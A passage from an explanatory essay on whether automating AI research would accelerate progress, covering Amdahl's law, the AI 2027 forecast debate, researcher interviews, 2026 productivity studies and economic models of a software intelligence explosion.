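The slower teams' results have some value too. Independent agreement makes a mistake less likely, though Merton notes that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently. A discovery can also go unnoticed, and a second announcement gives it another chance to become widely known. Scientists seem to recognise this value, at least in structural biology, where most teams beaten to a result still publish and receive only about 20% fewer citations.

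Two people may also discover the same result in different forms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. Church defined a procedure using a notation for functions, and Turing defined it using an imaginary machine. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent, but both were worth having, because programmers later built on Church's to design languages and theorists used Turing's to count the steps and memory a calculation needs.

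### Copies with the same ideas

The benefits of duplicating work depend on how independent the attempts are. Copies of one language model have the same training, so they may tend to take the same approach and make the same mistakes. Suppose a model can propose any of 51 promising ideas for a problem, and it proposes one of them half the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If 100 copies worked separately and each proposed one idea, about 50 would propose the most likely one, and together they would propose only about 33 different ideas.

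Real models do repeat themselves. For the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. The similarity between different companies' models is more worrying than each model's own repetition, because it suggests that mixing models adds less variety than expected. But a metaphor is a short answer to an open-ended question, and models may differ more when they have to respond to the details of a scientific problem.

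In an earlier test that came closer to research, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language-model agent write 4,000 brief research ideas on a given topic. Only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. They used a program to compare the ideas' wording, so some of the ideas they removed might have led to different experiments. Current models may also produce a wider range of ideas.

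The evidence from longer tasks is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of one Erdős conjecture contained three distinct arguments, so separate attempts by one model can differ in substance. But the compiler agents found different faults only after Carlini gave them different files.

Assigning different parts of a problem to different copies is harder when nobody knows what the parts are. The copies can instead propose ideas in rounds, seeing the earlier proposals before making new ones. In the example with 51 ideas, suppose the copies never repeat an idea from an earlier round and choose evenly among the rest once the favourite is taken. Five rounds of ten copies would produce about 40 different ideas, more than the hundred separate copies produced with twice as many proposals. But the rounds have to happen in order, so choosing ideas takes five times as long. The extra time matters little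 if each idea leads to a month of experiments, but it matters a lot if a copy can test an idea as quickly as it can think of one.

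## Automated researchers in an AI laboratory: the dispute over Amdahl's law

In an AI laboratory, testing an idea usually requires training or running a model, so progress takes computing time as well as thought. If language models did the researchers' work, the thinking could go much faster, because a company can run many copies at once and each can work faster than a person. Forecasters disagree about how much this would speed up research as a whole, and much of the argument is about Amdahl's law.

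### A century of research in two years

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes how AI might speed up its own development. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming job an AI company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's job faster and more cheaply. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human researcher. The last is general superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every kind of thinking.

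For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI help or more computing power, and how much AI would speed them up. The table gives their median estimates as reported in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. The last column shows how long each stage would take if the speedup stayed the same throughout.

| Stage | People alone | Speedup at the start | Time at that speedup |
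|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

More than a century of research would thus take less than two years. By the end, the speedup would have reached 2,000.

The essay objects that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. Besides running experiments, people who develop models collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for dangers, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. If 90% of the work goes 100 times faster and 10% doesn't speed up, the work as a whole goes only 9.2 times faster, the same as with a hundred workers and a serial fraction of 10%. The slow tenth then takes 92% of the time. For a 25-fold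 speedup, at most 4% of the work can stay at human speed. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

The author's reply to a reader of the essay gives an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but gives no real help with the other ten, the speedup is at most 100-fold, because those ten make up at least 1% of the work.

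### Good at everything, by definition

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast's milestones already exclude this situation. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, so an AI that couldn't help with ten of the activities wouldn't qualify.

Another comment adds that these AIs also think faster. Even if they are only as good as people at the ten activities, and extra copies don't help, they can do that 1% of the work 30 times faster. The ceiling on the speedup then rises from 100 to 3,000. Pure mathematics is an even clearer case because it needs no experiments. If every mathematician thought 1,000 times faster, they would finish proofs 1,000 times faster, however many steps had to be done in sequence.

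This reply is sound, but it doesn't cover work limited by something other than thinking speed. One reader lists physical jobs in data centres, such as replacing failed processors, laying cables and securing electricity. Experiments also take time to run, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the processors they run on.

*AI 2027* answers the objection differently, by arguing that the mix of work can change. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI makes only the choosing instant. Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed list of experiments, so it gives a twofold speedup. But if the AI also picks experiments that are three times as informative, the laboratory needs only a third as many and gets its result six times as fast as it would without AI.

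The essay's author accepts that this can happen but doubts that good choices can make up for every bottleneck. They also expect AI to become good at running experiments before it becomes good at choosing them. The forecasters disagree, partly because they see research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, as one fairly general skill.

A large amount of one kind of work can also partly replace another kind. An AI with mediocre taste could propose a thousand experiments and keep the best, if it could recognise them without much time or compute. Repeated attempts at a mathematical problem likewise depend on having an easy way to check the answers. If the only way to tell which proposal was good is to run a long or compute-intensive experiment, more proposals add little.

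The author's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The author had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not a system that can do everything needed to produce better models. Under the broader definition, the milestones may take longer to reach. The author still finds the very high speedups hard to believe, but admits that this may be a failure of intuition. The author also wants to know how quickly AI is improving at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Another open question is whether the speedups are possible when computing power, data and human experts stay roughly fixed.

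The withdrawal seems right, but Amdahl's law is still important before the milestones are reached. It applies directly when an AI is excellent at most of the work and poor at the rest, and a laboratory would have to get through that stage to build an AI that is good at everything.

### A company with one week

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment in which researchers become slower instead of faster. It compares three companies with the same total computing, measured in years of use of an H100, a widely used AI chip.

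| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Like today's, after rapid hiring | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

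AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Readers are meant to ignore that a real 50-year project could also run experiments for decades.

The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. It argues that if losing so much time and talent makes research ten times slower, gaining as much should make it at least ten times faster. Its best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be about 20 times faster. The argument already allows for diminishing returns to extra staff, because it treats the 50-fold increase in staff from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as worth about as much as the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

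Under Amdahl's law, slowing researchers' thinking can change the pace of research far more than speeding it up by the same factor. Suppose a company spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If its staff thought 50 times more slowly, the research would take 25.5 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, the research would go only 1.96 times as fast, because the experiments would still take just as long.

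The post considers a version of this objection. A farmer with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times more water hardly helps if the amount of land stays the same. Companies may likewise have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so that a shortage of either hurts more than a surplus helps. The post answers that beings who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could use the same argument to dismiss the value of human speed. In the half-and-half example they would be wrong, since human speed would make them 25.5 times as fast. This is a good reason not to assume that current researchers have reached the point where speed stops helping, but it doesn't show that they haven't. A laboratory could find out more by recording how much of its time it spends waiting.

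The post also points out that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful throughout, so research doesn't seem to need the ratio of chips to people to stay within a narrow range. One reader replies that the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which has grown far less because the models have grown too. Experiments on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, might never have revealed how to train models to reason. The post's author suggests that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size.

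Another reader objects that SlowCorp would do badly partly because its methods wouldn't suit its conditions. It has 625,000 chips per employee and too little time to finish an ordinary training run in its one week, while today's methods assume many more people per chip and much more time. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed other methods. Some of SlowCorp's imagined loss therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching gain. A third reader thinks that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and prefers an estimate of 10 to 20. The post assumes that the AIs think differently enough from one another to avoid this redundancy.

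Another suggestion from the comments is to build small models of how research steps depend on one another. The ninety-day project can serve as one if its experiments are computer runs that take five days each. A team of eight needs 20 days, ten of them spent waiting for two rounds of runs. Thinking 50 times faster cuts the other ten days to 0.2, so the project takes 10.2 days, about twice as fast. A 20-fold speedup would require finishing in one day, which leaves 0.4 days for each round. The team would need good enough research taste to learn as much from runs less than a tenth as long.

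### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much thinking. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

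| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | With the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

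Forethought summarises the estimates as 2 to 20 times the normal pace. Even the highest is below the 30-fold speed at which each copy thinks, so all five expected something other than thought to hold the work back. Most named the time experiments take to run. If everything else went 30 times faster and experiments didn't speed up at all, an overall speedup of 2 would mean that waiting for experiments takes 48% of the time today, and a speedup of 20 would mean it takes 2%.

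The researchers also disagreed about how much computing better thinking could save. One said experiments were already queueing for processors. Another thought preventing mistakes, including experiments that answer the wrong question, would make the experimental work two to five times as fast, but a third put the gain from removing bugs at 5%. Small experiments would gain most, because writing their code takes longer than running them. But some methods work only in large models, so small experiments can't replace all the large ones.

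It is also unclear whether the speedup would last. The fourth researcher expected it to fall from a factor of 10 over the first three years' worth of progress to about 3 over ten years' worth, while the first and fifth expected it to rise. One interviewee thought the company would use up the easy improvements and then need more computing power. Another expected abundant thinking to help find a new approach as important as the transformer.

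Forethought warns that it found these five people through its interviewers' own contacts, and that they probably expect faster progress than most researchers. The interviews date from March 2024, before anyone had much experience of AI agents doing research. The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons the researchers gave, since their numbers differ by more than a factor of ten.

### The milestone or the year

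These forecasts estimate how long a laboratory would need to make a given amount of progress, as in Amdahl's law, rather than how much more research it could do in a year, as in Gustafson's.

Suppose each of a laboratory's large training runs takes four months and is designed from the results of the one before. If a new capability needs six such runs, it is two years away even if the thinking between runs takes no time. But automated researchers could do ten times as much other work during those two years, such as small experiments, safety tests and separate projects. The research done per year could grow almost tenfold without bringing the capability any closer.

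Anyone whose plans depend on a date, such as a government that wants safeguards ready before AI can design weapons, needs to estimate the time to a fixed milestone. A company deciding how many chips to buy needs to estimate how much research can be done in a year, as does a safety team that wants to test as many models as possible before the next release.

Forecasters often combine the two, for instance by saying that a laboratory will make ten years of progress in one. This measures the extra research by the time it would normally have taken, as Gustafson's scaled speedup does. It predicts when a milestone will arrive only if the extra research shortens the chain of steps leading to it, for example by showing that three of the six training runs are unnecessary. The amount of extra research is also limited, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments only by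 making them smaller.

### Twice as many code changes

Measurements of software work in 2026 show what happens when one part of a job gets much faster. They mostly count what people produce in a month, so they are closer to Gustafson's question of how much work gets done in a fixed time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, a 2.09-fold increase. By then AI had written about 90% of them.

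AI may not have caused the whole increase. The group compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Pull requests became larger, which is evidence that people weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target.

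Reviewing didn't speed up as much. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures suggest that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on comments for the same share as before, careful review would probably have kept the total number of pull requests from doubling.

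Instead the company changed the process. The share of pull requests with automated review grew from 19% to 84%, and people approved many changes without comment. This supports the reply that the mix of work can change to get around a bottleneck. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so quality didn't collapse, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

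Automated review may work less well elsewhere. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45% of those only AI had reviewed and 68% of those only people had reviewed. People may have chosen to review the more promising ones, which could explain some or all of the gap. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer, and their organisations didn't deliver software measurably faster or more reliably.

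The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. They found that autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

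By Amdahl's formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 1.3-fold overall gain would mean that roughly 64% of the work on a release was not coding. Even instant coding would then produce only about 1.6 times as many releases. This estimate uses commits to measure coding speed, which may overstate the speedup because agents can make many small commits.

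Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.25. If AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, people use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort. In economists' standard formula, with equal starting weights on both kinds of effort, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. This seriously weakens the argument that abundant work of one kind can replace another, at least with the tools in the study. Future tools might do more of what only people do now, which would change the elasticity.

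App stores had moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more in total. An increase in output per month can therefore overstate progress.

Fewer measurements come from AI laboratories themselves. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that the company has found no sustained doubling of its progress. The two findings are compatible. If writing code took 30% of researchers' time and Claude saved four-fifths of that time, they would work only 1.3 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much time people spend explaining what they want and checking the result.

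### Human judgement as the serial part

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model around this remaining human work. A job consists of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends time checking results, correcting errors and dividing up the job, each in proportion to its size. Total human effort is

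H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

where the three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. Twice the job therefore takes twice the human effort, however good the AI is.

In one simulation, 30% of decisions were novel, and specifying each took one unit of effort. With an ordinary agent, a person spent 0.84 units per decision on average, mostly on correcting errors. A much better agent reduced this to 0.36. Even a perfect agent couldn't reduce it below 0.3, because the person would still have to specify the novel decisions.

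Liang compares ν to the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, but human judgements don't always have to be made one after another. Two people can make two unrelated decisions at the same time, and in the model, a job 100 times as large takes a team of the best size only about ten times as long. Decisions become serial when one person has to make them all. A company could remove that bottleneck by hiring more people or by letting the AI decide. *AI 2027* assumes that AI will become good enough to make the decisions.

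Liang also mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. With more agents, people can take on a larger number of routine jobs in the same time, even if they can't finish a new kind of job much sooner. This would explain why a company could make many more ordinary software changes without making fundamental discoveries more often.

The simulations can't confirm that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the job, because that result follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. One general instruction can settle many later decisions, and a computer can check some results without human help. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a job. For example, if the chance that an agent needs help with a decision fell from 1 at the first decision to 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, a person would have to specify only about ten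 decisions in a job of 10,000, and doubling the job would add fewer than one.

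## Economic models of a growing research workforce

Economists who model technological progress usually relate its pace directly to the number of researchers. Forecasters have used the economists' standard formula, the idea production function, to estimate what millions of automated researchers could achieve. The formula accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, but not for steps that researchers must do in order.

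### Crowding and difficulty

The idea production function is

growth = α S^λ A^(−β)

Growth is the rate at which technology improves, S is the number of researchers (not a speedup here), and A is the level of technology. The constant α only sets the scale. In AI, A often stands for software efficiency. If A doubles, developers can get the same performance from half the computing power.

The exponent λ, the returns to parallel research, describes crowding at a given moment. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ at 0.75, they make progress only 1.68 times as fast, because they repeat some of one another's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. With β at 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the level of technology, A, has doubled. If half the researchers leave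 a crowded field, each of the others achieves more, but new ideas remain as hard to find as before.

If λ is 0.75, a value assumed here for illustration, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 1,000^0.75 = 178 times as fast. Increasing thinking speed has a larger effect than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor. In the scenario with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast, progress is 30 × 30^0.75 = 385 times as fast if it rises in proportion to thinking speed and only the extra copies bring diminishing returns. Treating the combined factor of 900 as extra people working at normal speed would give only 900^0.75 = 164. Progress can rise in proportion to thinking speed only if experiments speed up too.

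Technology (A) grows at a constant rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, where S is the number of researchers. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this result to explain why economic growth was limited in the past, since human biology limits how fast a population can grow, a limit that doesn't apply to copies of a program.

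### Estimating λ

The best way to measure λ would be to change the number of researchers in a field while everything else stayed the same. Without such experiments, economists fit the formula to historical records. But from periods of steady growth, they can estimate only the ratio λ/β. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year and technology grows 3%, the ratio is 0.75. That fits λ = 0.75 with β = 1 just as well as λ = 0.375 with β = 0.5. Yet a thousandfold increase in researchers would give a 178-fold speedup if λ = 0.75 and only a 13-fold speedup if λ = 0.375. Economists can tell the exponents apart only if the record includes times when the number of researchers grew unusually fast or slowly.

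*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast. An exponent above 1 means that each researcher achieves more when there are more of them. Specialisation could have this effect in a small field, but it is hard to believe that the effect would last through a thousandfold increase.

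Growth in computing power over the same years is a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with progress that depended on more computing. Ho and Whitfill's count of researchers is also rough, because it covers people who had published papers in each subfield but leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed. Economists have also mostly checked such formulas against growth of a few percent a year, which is little evidence of how they apply to a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

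AI companies could collect better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Using AI agents instead of people would make this experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though managers may not know.

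### When research feeds on itself

So far S has been independent of A. Now suppose that AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so S = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula gives

growth = αk^λ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If β is greater, growth slows even though the workforce keeps expanding. Forecasters write the ratio λ/β as r and call the accelerating case, where r is above 1, a software intelligence explosion.

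Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example with one automated researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings instead take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into eight months.

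The table gives the estimates of r that Eth and Davidson collected from the history of several kinds of software.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. Because the estimates leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities, their best guess for AI software is higher, roughly 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. That range includes both acceleration and a gradual slowdown.

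An r below 1 would still allow a burst of rapid progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as capable in just under a year, although each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly an explosion could develop with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Taken literally, the formula reaches infinite progress two months later.

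The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how sharply. If λ were 0.75 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months instead of 17. Uncertainty about λ therefore affects the timing even if the estimates of r are right.

The main objection is that estimates of r use data from years in which researchers had growing computing power. New hardware let them run more experiments and discover methods that work only in large models. With fixed hardware, they might run out of easy improvements sooner. Forethought answers that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new method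 will work at that scale.

The formula also leaves out the time training runs take, which is often months for a leading model. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a bigger model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because nobody has direct evidence of how far developers can shorten the runs.

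### A ceiling on useful researchers

With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. Yet if one team could do it in a year and λ were 0.75, then by the formula a team two million times as large could do it in ten minutes.

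Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, which he says depends on "parallelization technology". This includes anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates AI agents would raise the ceiling, and so would an accurate simulator of the factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the amount researchers supply and the amount this technology can use.

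Two things limit how much adding researchers can speed up research. First, experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Second, researchers must coordinate. A million of them need plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results and combine their work.

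Running every possible experiment at once wouldn't remove the ceiling. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and just storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

λ is probably not constant, even without a hard ceiling. The chance model of independent discovery, for example, implies an exponent of about 0.96 in a sparsely studied field but only 0.45 in a crowded one.

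Progress after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the technology keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds and progress can explode. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't keep raising it.

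As a numerical example of these cases, suppose that λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 again, and that the workforce doubles whenever software does but has already reached the ceiling.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 76% |
| 1.8-fold | 88% |
| 1.65-fold | 100% |
| No rise | about 200% |

Whether growth is explosive or steady can thus depend on a small difference in how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of parallelization technology. If so, the ceiling hardly affected the data economists use to estimate λ, and those data may reveal little about how fast it rises.

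Automation could also raise the ceiling a great deal at the start, because new copies of a model don't need years of training. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models need no more computing power to run than today's. Even if a laboratory with 2,000 researchers could use only 200,000, λ = 0.75 would make its progress about 32 times as fast, provided that experiments kept up. A ceiling that prevents endless acceleration can therefore still allow a very large jump.

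Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, accept part of Trammell's argument. They acknowledge that the standard models break down for extremely large workforces, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. But this doesn't show that an explosion would stop early, since nobody has measured how high the ceiling is.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the group size at which extra AI agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. They could also test whether better coordination tools raise that size.

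A fixed period makes the results harder to interpret, because a larger group gets further and then faces harder improvements. A better test would compare how long each group takes to reach the same result. If 10 agents took 20 hours and 100 agents took 5, ten times as many agents would give a speedup of 4, so λ would be about 0.6 over that range. Researchers could repeat this with larger groups to see whether λ stays constant or falls towards zero.

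### Weak links and experiments

The standard formula also treats all research labour as one quantity. Weak-link models divide research into tasks that all contribute to the result, so slow progress on a few of them can hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

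Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses such a model, which closely resembles one that Jones and Tonetti apply to economic growth. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, people can raise research output, compared with having no AI, by a factor of at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, the formula becomes 1/(1 − a), which is Amdahl's limit on speedup when the serial fraction is the share of tasks left to people.

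| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses 0.61. The table shows how much the results depend on this number, especially once AI can do most of the work. With 0.61 and AI doing 90% of the tasks, the remaining human tasks hardly limit progress until it is hundreds of times as fast.

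AI may also be much better at improving some parts of software than others. If so, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", and Amdahl's law limits the overall gain from the parts that improve. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Computing power for experiments may also limit progress. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which suggests that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help, because developers would use the improvement to train larger models, and the experiments would have to grow with them. This limit may not matter much if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well researchers can replace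 computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

### Efficiency and capability

In the standard formula, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

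Both have to improve quickly for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets ever more AI labour for the same tasks and has to wait for people to do the others. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to research are

efficiency: λη/β

capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

where η says how fast efficiency rises with the level of technology and μ says how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Both returns must be above 1, and the smaller one determines how fast progress accelerates.

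Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that draw each uncertain number at random from its plausible range, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Of the inputs, sources disagree most about the rate of efficiency progress, by about a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth have one.

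The capability estimate depends on a longer chain of assumptions. It starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. To convert this into a share of all research tasks, Tadepalli assumes that the number of very long tasks falls off in a regular way. If some necessary tasks are hard for reasons other than length, the share could grow more slowly. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so 49% isn't a complete estimate of the probability of an explosion.

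### Feedback beyond software

Progress could accelerate even if software feedback were too weak to accelerate it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one part makes research in other parts more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite.

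No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the simulation is more useful as an argument that growth could become very rapid before reaching a limit. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as how much remains to automate at any moment. But Trammell says economists' models have so far left out parallelization technology, so they may overstate how much research a rapidly growing workforce can do. The wider economic effects would also take longer than improvements in software, because people have to build chip factories and power plants.

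Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback in AI research is now. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one scale. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which implies that each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much effort as the last. Each tripling of efficiency also raises the index by about seven points. For AI to supply the additional effort by itself, each one-point gain has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

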